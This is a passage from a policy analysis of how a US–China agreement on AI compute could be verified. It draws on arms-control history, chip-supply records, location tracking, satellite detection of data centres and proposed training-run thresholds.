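In the last case, any inspection thorough enough to deter B would tempt A to attack. The minimum thoroughness needed to deter B also rises as inspections leak more, because a better-informed A can demand more, which leaves less to reward B. If inspections leaked nothing, some deal would always be possible without perfect monitoring, however tempting it was to cheat.

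Coe and Vaynman think the budget for inspectors is usually trivial compared with the cost of an arms race, so the main concern with inspecting compute is probably how much it would expose.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It had hidden earlier work so well that only very intrusive inspections could have reassured Washington. But the United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that hid the weapons programmes also protected Saddam personally, and he lived in the palaces that were big enough to conceal a laboratory.

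Iraq mostly obstructed visits to sites like these. In recorded meetings, Saddam and his officials discussed whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Governments could make the same mistake with compute. If China refused a trial inspection, the schedule above would release more American data centres, even if China had declared every chip and was only protecting a military user in the building.

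Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman found that the British Admiralty saw no need to inspect ships, since it expected to hear of a new battleship long before it was finished. Soldiers and aircraft were harder to check. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and factories that built airliners could switch to making bombers.

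Inspection could have solved this, as Allied supervision of Germany after the First World War had shown. But Britain refused to allow inspectors at home because they would have discovered how little war material it had left, a shortage the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain mainly worried that France would learn of the shortage and stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. A state may therefore want to hide weakness from its allies as much as from its enemies.

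In 1951 the CIA wrote that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room to hide things but force the United States to disclose more. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited missile launchers in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to spy satellites, which could detect silos and submarines and made inspectors unnecessary. But Moscow had another reason to reject the freeze, as it had fewer weapons than the United States at the time.

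In the INF talks, the United States first demanded the right to inspect any missile-related site at any time. As a treaty came closer, US officials realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American factories working on stealth technology and advanced radar. They nicknamed the proposal "Fruit Loops" because it might have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast-cereal plant. The CIA suggested dropping on-site inspections altogether.

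The banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 had identical first stages and came from the same Soviet factory. To tell them apart, the negotiators settled on a limited inspection using an X-ray sensor at the factory's exit. American engineers designed the sensor to measure the second stage without anyone opening the canister. Inspectors learned which missile was leaving and very little else. Even so, the Soviets later complained that the sensor's images were several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed.

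Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about secrecy. Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, objected that inspectors in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning the disorganised state of Soviet divisions. The political leaders overruled him because they had concluded that the secrecy protected the military's reputation more than the country. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, cite this as an example of how a state's view of what it must hide can change. The case also makes the theory harder to test, because a leader who wants a treaty for other reasons, as Gorbachev did, may convince himself that the risks of inspection are small.

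Coe and Vaynman calculate that the three arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows how much was at stake, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. The evidence is strongest for Iraq and for the interwar powers, where the people refusing inspections explained their reasons in private.

### Telling military from civilian use

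In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask which technologies this problem affects most. Their first variable is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they can convert it. When the two uses look alike, a state needs closer monitoring to catch cheating. Their second variable is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more an inspector learns about things the agreement doesn't cover.

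To test this, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to deliver weapons, from early firearms to cyber weapons. Because some of these technologies changed over time, the list produced 29 cases. They scored each case high or low on both variables, then used archives and treaty texts to see whether states had reached agreements and what had hindered them.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
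|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases. The superpowers limited long-range missiles and banned nuclear weapons in orbit. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. States often agreed limits, relying on intelligence or on restricted inspections. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases. States controlled nuclear, chemical and early biological technology but not the other three. | 5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons. The only agreement was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. |

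Nuclear technology shows why integration matters. The same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. But they learn little there about a country's tanks, aircraft or ships. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from West Germany's reactors, but raised no wider military objection.

Anti-satellite weapons had both problems. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and the Soviets wanted a ban to cover the American space shuttle. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a full ban would be impossible to verify, and that inspections might reveal too much about American military and civilian satellites.

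Unlike Coe and Vaynman, Vaynman and Volpe explain the 1972 missile agreement by the growing difference between missiles and space rockets. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union launched both from similar pads. Later it moved the missiles into silos, while its space rockets became bigger and stayed at well-known launch sites. The two explanations are compatible, since a satellite photograph is only useful if the object in it is recognisably a missile.

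The study has limits. Vaynman and Volpe did the scoring themselves on a two-level scale, and only five cases fall into the worst group. They left out components such as microprocessors, so they didn't test anything like a limit on AI chips. They argue that including components would have made their results look stronger, because nobody has signed treaties on them, but that states may have had little reason to want such treaties.

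Coe and Vaynman expect attempts to control military AI to face insurmountable problems, because the difference between a military and a civilian system lies in its code and states won't show each other their code. This is a good reason to doubt a ban on military AI, but it is less of a problem for a limit on all AI chips, which doesn't require telling the two uses apart. Coe and Vaynman give an interwar equivalent, a ban on all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies could have checked it easily, but it would have done great damage to civilian life. A ceiling on total compute is a much milder version of the same idea, which makes checking simpler by restricting commercial users along with the army.

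### Data centres beside older weapons

| | Warships | Silo-based missiles | Biological facilities | AI data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Countability** | Few and large | Silos are easy to count, the missiles inside less so | Buildings are easy to count, what grows in them is not | Buildings are easy to count, chips much harder from outside |
| **Visibility from outside** | High, with years in open shipyards | High | Low, since a weapons plant can look like a vaccine plant | High for large sites, low for what the chips are doing |
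| **Civilian use** | Merchant ships, which look different | Space launches, from different rockets and sites | Medicine, food and industry | Almost every kind of business and research |
| **What an inspector would learn** | Ship designs and the condition of the port | Missile designs and the layout of the base | Trade secrets and biodefence work | Chip stocks, bottlenecks, customers and research methods |
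| **Ease of copying the product** | Each ship takes years | Each missile needs a factory | A small sample can grow into a large stock | A finished model is a file |
| **Time to convert to forbidden use** | Months, with poor results | Probably years | Perhaps days or weeks | Minutes or hours |

The times in the last row are rough judgements. A large data centre is about as easy to find as a shipyard, but its owner can change its use even faster than the owner of a biological plant can. How fast depends on what the treaty forbids. If it forbids undeclared training runs, the owner of any large cluster can violate it with a few commands. If it only limits the number of chips, a cheater has to buy and install more, which takes months and leaves traces.

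Coe and Vaynman make a similar comparison for nuclear weapons. A ban on producing bomb material would require inspecting a few large plants that work slowly. A ban on turning the material into bombs could require inspecting many military bases, because the work is small-scale, quick and easy to pass off as tests of ordinary explosives. Chips are somewhat like bomb material, since making them takes large, specialised factories, and training runs are more like building the bomb. The comparison fails in one respect, because people keep using chips for other confidential work after inspectors have counted them.

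Talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention failed in disputes over commercial secrets, defence research and export controls. According to a history that Coe and Vaynman cite, the United States gave up the chance to inspect Russian laboratories mainly to protect its own biodefence programme. The chemical weapons regime is stronger, but Baker and colleagues note that no state has ever used its right to demand a challenge inspection at a suspicious site.

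### What a monitor of training runs would learn

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this research to a specific agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and undeclared runs of that size would be illegal. Laboratories, cloud companies and data-centre operators would keep tamper-evident records. A joint office would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong. The agreement would give warning but wouldn't limit what either side could train.

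Daley assumes both countries want such warning. They might want it if each expected the other to keep developing AI and neither expected a small lead to last. A country that hoped to turn its lead into a lasting monopoly would have no reason to join, because warning would help its rival catch up.

To confirm that a run stayed below the limit, a monitor might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are, how data moves between them and what program is running. From the same measurements, it could also work out things it shouldn't know, including how quickly the country can gather compute in an emergency, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do secret government work and how a leading laboratory trains its models.

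Better tools can increase this exposure. Even if a laboratory reports only that each of its runs was within the rules, a long series of reports may reveal how often it runs experiments. Records of chip failures may show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst who combines these records with electricity use, satellite images and job advertisements could learn about development schedules or mobilisation plans. The other side can also keep the data and analyse them again with stronger AI in five years, so a government has to judge today what a future system might find.

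*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), an earlier article by Vaynman, explains why AI is an awkward tool for inspectors. A state can accept a camera with a fixed view because it knows what the camera records. The article calls this demonstrable control over information. A human inspector offers less control, because nobody can check what he remembers after leaving, and an AI system that the other side keeps secret offers even less. States may therefore find it easier to agree on an old, well-understood instrument than on a better new one.

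Daley mainly argues that these problems reinforce each other. Fear of spying leads a government to release less data, which makes the other side less sure that the government is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more proof, which requires more access and renews the fear of spying. Daley doesn't measure how strong this loop is, and the INF sensor shows that technology can also weaken it by collecting less data. Daley's warning applies mainly to tools that collect everything and sort through it later.

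### Three inspections or seven

No instrument can determine how much doubt a government should accept. Daley's example is the attempt to ban all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union argued over how many suspicious events inspectors could investigate on site each year. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three visits, while Washington wanted seven. Daley points out that neither figure came from a technical expert.

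The record mostly supports him. In an April letter to Khrushchev, President John F. Kennedy and British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan said the West had already come down from about twenty inspections. They attributed the remaining gap to "two different lines of reasoning" (U.S. Department of State, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* dates the Soviet offer of three to August 1960. Khrushchev often said that more than three would amount to spying, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

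In a reply published with Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Khrushchev also said that he thought inspections were generally unnecessary and had offered two or three only to get an agreement. Kennedy mentioned the concerns of Congress in his letter, but he also said inspections were essential to any reliable ban. His scientists could explain why instruments left some events in doubt, which was a reason to have inspections but didn't determine how many.

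The two sides also misunderstood each other. The Soviets believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean, in talks held without an interpreter, had hinted at two to four inspections. Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten. They also hadn't agreed on how inspectors would work, which was another obstacle. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of any inspections, and the treaty signed in August banned tests everywhere except underground.

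An agreement on compute would also require governments to decide how large an undeclared training run inspectors must be able to catch, how reliably and how soon. Opponents could treat any conceivable way of cheating as proof that the agreement was worthless. Critics of the test ban did this with the idea of muffling a bomb by exploding it in a huge cavern. The method was real, but they assumed conditions that made it look easy.

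### A channel for one fact

Daley proposes a remedy he calls filterability. The monitoring system should pass on only whether a country has complied, and the inspected country should be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. The joint office might learn that a declared run stayed below the limit, but not how the laboratory trained the model. Cryptographic checks might make this possible. Before anyone relies on them, Daley would have experts test how much leaks after many queries, or when someone combines the answers with other information.

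The INF sensor is the closest historical precedent, but it worked because two missiles had different dimensions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that AI has no equivalent, since methods for examining a model's inner workings don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. The amount of computation is easier to measure than a model's capabilities, so a filtered channel seems more realistic for Daley's agreement than for a ban on dangerous models.

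Daley acknowledges that although researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, nobody has shown that a whole system could withstand a hostile government. A filter also can't stop intelligence agencies from learning the same things in other ways. He therefore proposes that the two countries test monitoring methods together before they take firm positions, with agreed assumptions about how a cheater would behave. Scientists did this for the later nuclear test ban, but it took two decades. For AI, Daley wants short rounds of testing, which could start unofficially.

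Coe and Vaynman suggest another kind of filter, a third party that sees everything and reports only whether a state is complying. This removes the trade-off if both sides trust the third party, but they might not, because there were American spies among the inspectors in Iraq.

### Why compute may still be easier than it looks

Optimists reply that a large training run is an industrial undertaking that needs thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and cooling, and a supply chain that depends on very few companies. Daley accepts that this makes training compute sensible to monitor for now, partly because evidence appears before the model is finished. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Baker's view that, with some preparation, verification would be no harder than the problems nuclear arms control has managed.

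Having few chip suppliers also makes inspection less intrusive. If a manufacturer in Taiwan reports how many chips it sold to an American company, inspectors have a starting count before they enter any American building. This works less well for chips that China makes itself or smuggles in. A developer could also split a run between several cloud companies to stay under the limit, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares to splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting rules.

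Governments can also ease the trade-off by choosing carefully where they build. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be least risky in open societies and at sites owned by civilian companies with no military role. Many American data centres fit this description, while China's closer control of information may make inspections riskier for Beijing. The US Army's plan to host commercial data centres on its bases would worsen the trade-off, because a foreign inspector would have to enter a base to count commercial chips. If Washington expects to trade inspections for Chinese restraint, it should keep the sites it plans to open separate from those used for secret work.

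*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* points out that admitting inspectors to a base reveals little about its location if commercial satellites already show it. Satellites also show the largest data centres, so exchanging site lists, as *The Closing Window* recommends, would do little harm to security. Counting the chips inside would reveal more, and checking what they are used for would reveal much more again, which is a good reason to negotiate the three measures in that order.

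## Counting chips and finding undeclared data centres

At the first milestone in the schedule imagined earlier, the two countries exchange declarations listing their AI chips and the sites that hold them. A government could cheat by leaving some out, so each country needs a separate estimate of how many chips the other has and a way to find any missing from the list.

### Building a baseline

Investigators estimate a country's stock of chips by adding up those it has made and imported, then subtracting those it has exported or scrapped. They compare the result with the country's declaration. If the records point to 2.5 million H100-equivalents and the country declares 2.1 million, it has to account for the other 400,000. They might be in transit, broken or hidden.

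Useful records exist because so few companies make advanced chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), TSMC makes most of these chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory, which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. Investigators can compare figures from each stage, so a chipmaker that wanted to hide part of its output would need its memory suppliers to understate their deliveries too.

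Memory also helps put a limit on what China can make by itself. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic suppliers could provide in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Sales records show who bought the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the world's compute among its owners using vendors' accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. But vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers, and the chips can take weeks or months more to come into use. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year, chips sold in the past two months make up about 15% of all those ever sold. A country that honestly declared only its working chips could therefore report far fewer than the sales figures show, so the parties would need to agree on a date for the count and on how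 to treat chips in transit.

ChinaTalk tried this kind of count for China, adding up chips from four sources. The last column lists the records that would probably narrow each estimate the most.

| Source of compute | Estimate in H100-equivalents | 90% range | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Nvidia's and AMD's sales |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Location checks and resellers' accounts |
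| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Factory and memory records in China |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Cloud companies' customer records |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

A second ChinaTalk author worked backwards from what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and reached almost the same total. The two compared results only after finishing, so their agreement is somewhat reassuring. But a single news story can change the smuggling estimate a lot. Reports of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China raised the estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. The number of chips rented abroad is just as uncertain but easier to investigate, because Washington could, without Beijing's help, require American cloud companies to identify their customers.

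Even an honest declaration can mislead if the parties haven't agreed on units. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's article cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops (here, one petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second) at the end of 2025. That is about 800,000 H100-equivalents if the speech counted 8-bit operations, and 1.6 million if it counted 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs half as fast.

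Inspectors can check an agreed list of sites by sampling it. If a country declares 200 sites and has misreported 20 of them, visiting 15 at random gives about an 80% chance of catching at least one false entry. Sampling the list can't find sites that were left off it.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Seven of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of where each chip is. To keep it accurate, inspectors have to notice when chips move. One way is to have a server in a known place send the chip a message and time its reply, which no other chip can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives one millisecond after the message was sent, the chip is at most 100 kilometres away.

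Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking for American chips sent abroad. Lawmakers introduced the tracking bill, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025. It is part of the annual defence package, which Congress had not yet passed when Eastland reported on 4 December 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options in the draft were inspections, statements from companies, or location signals from the chips.

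The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill requires only "periodic" inspections, which could give owners time to move chips beforehand. That version also covered only chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it would not help count chips in American data centres, which China would want to know about.

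The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking.

On 30 November Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software estimates a chip's location from server data and signal delays, and it already covers more than 100,000 processors, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia gave no start date. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown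 University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

Locating a chip to within twenty miles is enough for export control officials, who want to know whether it is in Malaysia or Shanghai, but inspectors would need to know which building to visit. The software also doesn't cover Huawei's chips, and Beijing would probably refuse to let an American company track processors inside China. An arms-control registry would have to cover chips already in use as well as new ones, using a tracking method that both governments could examine.

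### Why hidden capacity fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, start from the principle that any compute large enough to break an agreement must be under control. They divide the work into three sub-problems:

- preventing escape, so that nobody uses monitored chips to break the rules;
- preventing uncontrolled acquisition, so that all new chips go to monitored sites;
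- detecting hidden capacity, so that existing chips outside the system come under monitoring or out of use.

They then ask which of these gets hardest as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls. Their answer covers only technical feasibility, and only for specialised AI chips. It excludes legal and commercial obstacles, and how China and the United States would check each other's enforcement.

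Inspectors can cut the power to a monitored building if they can't tell what its chips are doing, which gives them a dependable last resort for preventing escape. Lower thresholds bring more sites under monitoring, which raises the cost, but inspectors can still watch each chip.

The last resort for new chips is to stop producing them. Only a handful of factories, packaging plants and memory suppliers matter. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today. One might become feasible if the compute needed for a violation fell far enough, but it would still be larger and easier to find than the data centres inspectors would then be looking for.

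Nobody can inspect or switch off a building they haven't found, so there is no comparable last resort for hidden capacity. If the parties tracked every new chip from the first day of an agreement, they would only have to find the hidden stock once. But two of the eight treaty proposals in the comparison, one by Al Ramiah and colleagues and one by Aguirre, include no measures for finding that stock.

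Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to see how much is already known. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. But it had identified the buildings housing only 15% of the total, or about 3 million chips.

The "chips" are probably H100-equivalents, since ChinaTalk gives Epoch AI's world total as 20 million in that unit. Tracing means estimating each company's share from sales figures, because nobody has followed the individual chips. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese figure, so some of the compute it attributes to other owners is probably in China.

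The 15% figure is already out of date. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says its database of sites covered 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 sites in November 2025, and Epoch AI now lists 96. An earlier dataset, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), had over 500 systems but captured only 10–20% of capacity. So most of the missing compute was probably in ordinary buildings that researchers had not yet examined.

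Progress has slowed, though. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the database had 86 sites and 44% coverage in September, so ten more sites added only two percentage points while the world total kept growing. The 90% range for the latest figure runs from 30% to 79%. The share of the world's compute that is missing is hard to estimate without knowing the total.

### What satellites and power records can find

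Epoch AI recognises an AI data centre by its cooling equipment, its backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. Its researchers usually begin with a tip. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, noticed a large area of cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana.

They can also estimate a site's size from its cooling fans. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. About 80% of their power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But they have made larger mistakes, such as first estimating a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts because they mistook one type of cooling equipment for another.

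A treaty would need rules for reading satellite images of data centres before the parties could use one as evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse these images.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat but can fit in a building of 2,000 square metres. It needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building that small. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 43% of US commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

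A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Drones and aircraft can take sharper pictures, but these also show only the outside.

The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single small study in 2025, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that classifies buildings in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below it (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). The sample included nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the study doesn't establish the smallest site anyone could find, and that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

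The limit also depends on the chips. At the power use per H100-equivalent of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, 10 megawatts supports fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents, so satellites could find Huawei clusters at a lower computing capacity than Nvidia clusters.

Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than finding one in a large country. Epoch AI warns that it may be missing many sites below 100 megawatts, ten times Clymer's limit, and that together these could hold a lot of compute. Even some large buildings are hard to assess, such as Amazon's standard design, which can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside.

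Power records can help because data centres draw large, steady amounts of electricity. But so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Lowering the limit from 10 megawatts to 0.1 could therefore give investigators about eight to ninety times as many data centres to check, as well as more of the other buildings with similar power use.

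Investigators also need utilities to hand over their records. The United States is about to collect more of this information under a permitting law that President Trump signed on 3 December (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). The law requires data centres to report their energy use to the federal government, according to Mint's *What’s in the Landmark Permitting Bill Heading to Trump’s Desk*. Washington could include those reports in its declaration and ask Beijing for the same.

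People who work with the chips may know about sites that instruments miss. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines collected for illegal chip exports. A treaty could include a similar reward. But someone in China who reported a secret state project to foreign inspectors would take a much greater risk than an American reporting a smuggler. Small sites also have fewer people who could report them.

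### How large a hidden site could be

Everything so far assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a government is trying to, investigators cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be difficult to conceal. For an upper bound, they look at ownership and expect further work to trace much of the compute that Epoch AI hasn't assigned to a company, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for worldwide. That figure is a guess about the results of future tracing, and it is little help in estimating how many of those chips are in one place.

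A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have about as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2023, which Epoch AI estimates at 103,000 H100-equivalents. Running at half its peak speed, it could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about two months. A site with 10,000 would need about 19 months.

How much a hidden data centre matters depends on the agreement. Under a limit on each country's total compute, a hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would add about 5% to the 2 million that Epoch AI's figures imply for China, and would hardly change the balance with the United States. Under a ban on training new frontier models, the same site could be enough to train one while everyone else had stopped. A limit on total compute can therefore work with much weaker detection than a training ban.

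### Why compute limits age

Four of the eight proposals set numerical thresholds. The lowest is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². The other three proposals with thresholds are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025.

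The last column of the table gives the number of H100-equivalents that could reach each ban's compute threshold in six months at half their peak speed.

| Proposal | Bans training above | Licenses or monitors training above | H100-equivalents needed to reach the ban in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 65 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | Not specified | 650 |
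| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 65,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 65,000 |

A cluster large enough to break the 10²⁷ limit in six months would need about 65 megawatts, so satellites would have a good chance of finding it. A cluster that could break MIRI's much lower limit would fit in the container described above, so the parties would have to rely on tracking the chips themselves. MIRI's draft would put even clusters of 16 H100s under monitoring.

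MIRI set the limit this low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and Scher and colleagues think a limit that is too high would be far worse than one that is too low. Some capable models are already only slightly above it. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5×10²⁴.

Miotti and colleagues would also cap the speed of any one cluster at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 5,000 H100-equivalents), and Aguirre would cap it at 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 50,000). The largest site in Epoch AI's database, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.1 million, so either cap would require its owner to dismantle most of it or split it up.

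All of these limits weaken as algorithms improve. CNAS cites an eight-month halving time for the compute needed to reach a given capability, which is a 2.8-fold fall each year. Suppose we round this to threefold, and that a forbidden task needs 100,000 H100-equivalents when the agreement starts.

| Years after the agreement starts | H100-equivalents needed | Approximate power | Could satellites find the site? |
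|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100 MW | Probably |
| 1 | 33,000 | 33 MW | Probably |
| 2 | 11,000 | 11 MW | Close to the limit |
| 3 | 3,700 | 3.7 MW | Probably not |
| 4 | 1,200 | 1.2 MW | Very unlikely |

The last column assumes that nobody is hiding the site. A hidden site of 11,000 H100-equivalents that posed no threat when the agreement began could carry out the forbidden task two years later without adding chips. If requirements fell twofold a year, they would take 3.3 years to reach 10,000 H100-equivalents. They would take one year if AI systems sped up research so much that requirements fell tenfold a year.

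Governments can lower the threshold as algorithms improve, but then they have to find smaller sites. Scher and colleagues would instead slow the threshold's decline by banning some research into better algorithms, and would enforce the ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers. But a research ban is much harder to check than a limit on data centres, because researchers can develop ideas without a data centre.

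Spreading training over several sites also weakens limits. The chips in a large training run normally exchange results constantly, so developers put them close together. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that methods needing less communication let developers use more scattered hardware. Ten sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents each have as much computing capacity as one site with 10,000, though splitting the work may reduce efficiency somewhat.

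It is unclear how far training can be scattered across sites. ChinaTalk wrote that communication delays would probably stop Chinese companies from using their rented foreign chips for large-scale training, but a reader doubted that distance was the main obstacle. If scattered training becomes practical, limiting the size of each site will be much less useful than limiting a country's total.

Developers can also improve a model after its initial training, for instance by training it further on difficult problems. This post-training can start from an existing model, so a country could download DeepSeek-R1 and improve it without repeating the original run. MIRI's draft therefore sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training. At half their peak speed, six or seven H100-equivalents could reach that limit in six months.

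*A Narrow Path* would require a licence for changes of any size that make a model more capable. This avoids having to set a numerical threshold but leaves inspectors with nothing to measure. Training limits also do not cover the computation that a finished model uses to work through a problem.

### Matching a total that nobody can bound

A state that ties its expansion to its rival's compute has to decide which estimate to use. Suppose the United States offered to limit its compute to four times China's. With ChinaTalk's 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents, the American limit could be from 7.2 to 19.2 million. American cloud providers, which have 16 million, would have to scrap more than half at the lower end but could add a fifth at the upper end. The formula would also count some chips twice, because Chinese companies rent them from American ones.

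Each government would have reason to choose the estimate that suits it. A cautious American planner would assume 4.8 million and build to match, and Beijing could not disprove that figure without opening sites it wants to keep closed. If Beijing built more in response, the planner would take that as confirmation of his estimate.

A promise that lapses when China's total passes a certain level has the same weakness. If the level were 3.5 million, 25% above ChinaTalk's central estimate, it would still be well within the present range of uncertainty. A new smuggling case could lead American analysts to conclude that China had crossed it, even if China had installed no chips since the agreement began.

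Fixed tranches like those in the schedule avoid this problem, as long as each depends on something inspectors can observe, such as whether China explains an undeclared site above 10 megawatts within 60 days. Washington could also keep some finished capacity in reserve, in proportion to what China might be hiding. If inspectors can't rule out a secret site of 100,000 H100-equivalents, a reserve of that size would let the United States respond without building for a total it can only guess at. The reserve would have to grow as better algorithms made each hidden chip more useful.

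## Checking what declared chips are used for

Counting chips is enough to check a limit on a country's total compute. If an agreement restricts training, the owner of a declared data centre also has to show that its chips did not carry out a forbidden run, without revealing its models, its data or any military work on the same machines. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) point out in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* that computations leave no physical traces. So someone has to record what the chips are doing as they run, or the owner has to keep enough information for others to repeat the computation.

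Nuclear inspectors also know roughly how often to visit, because they can estimate how long a country would need to make enough uranium for one bomb. Nobody can yet predict AI progress well enough to set a similar timetable, so most proposals rely on continuous records.

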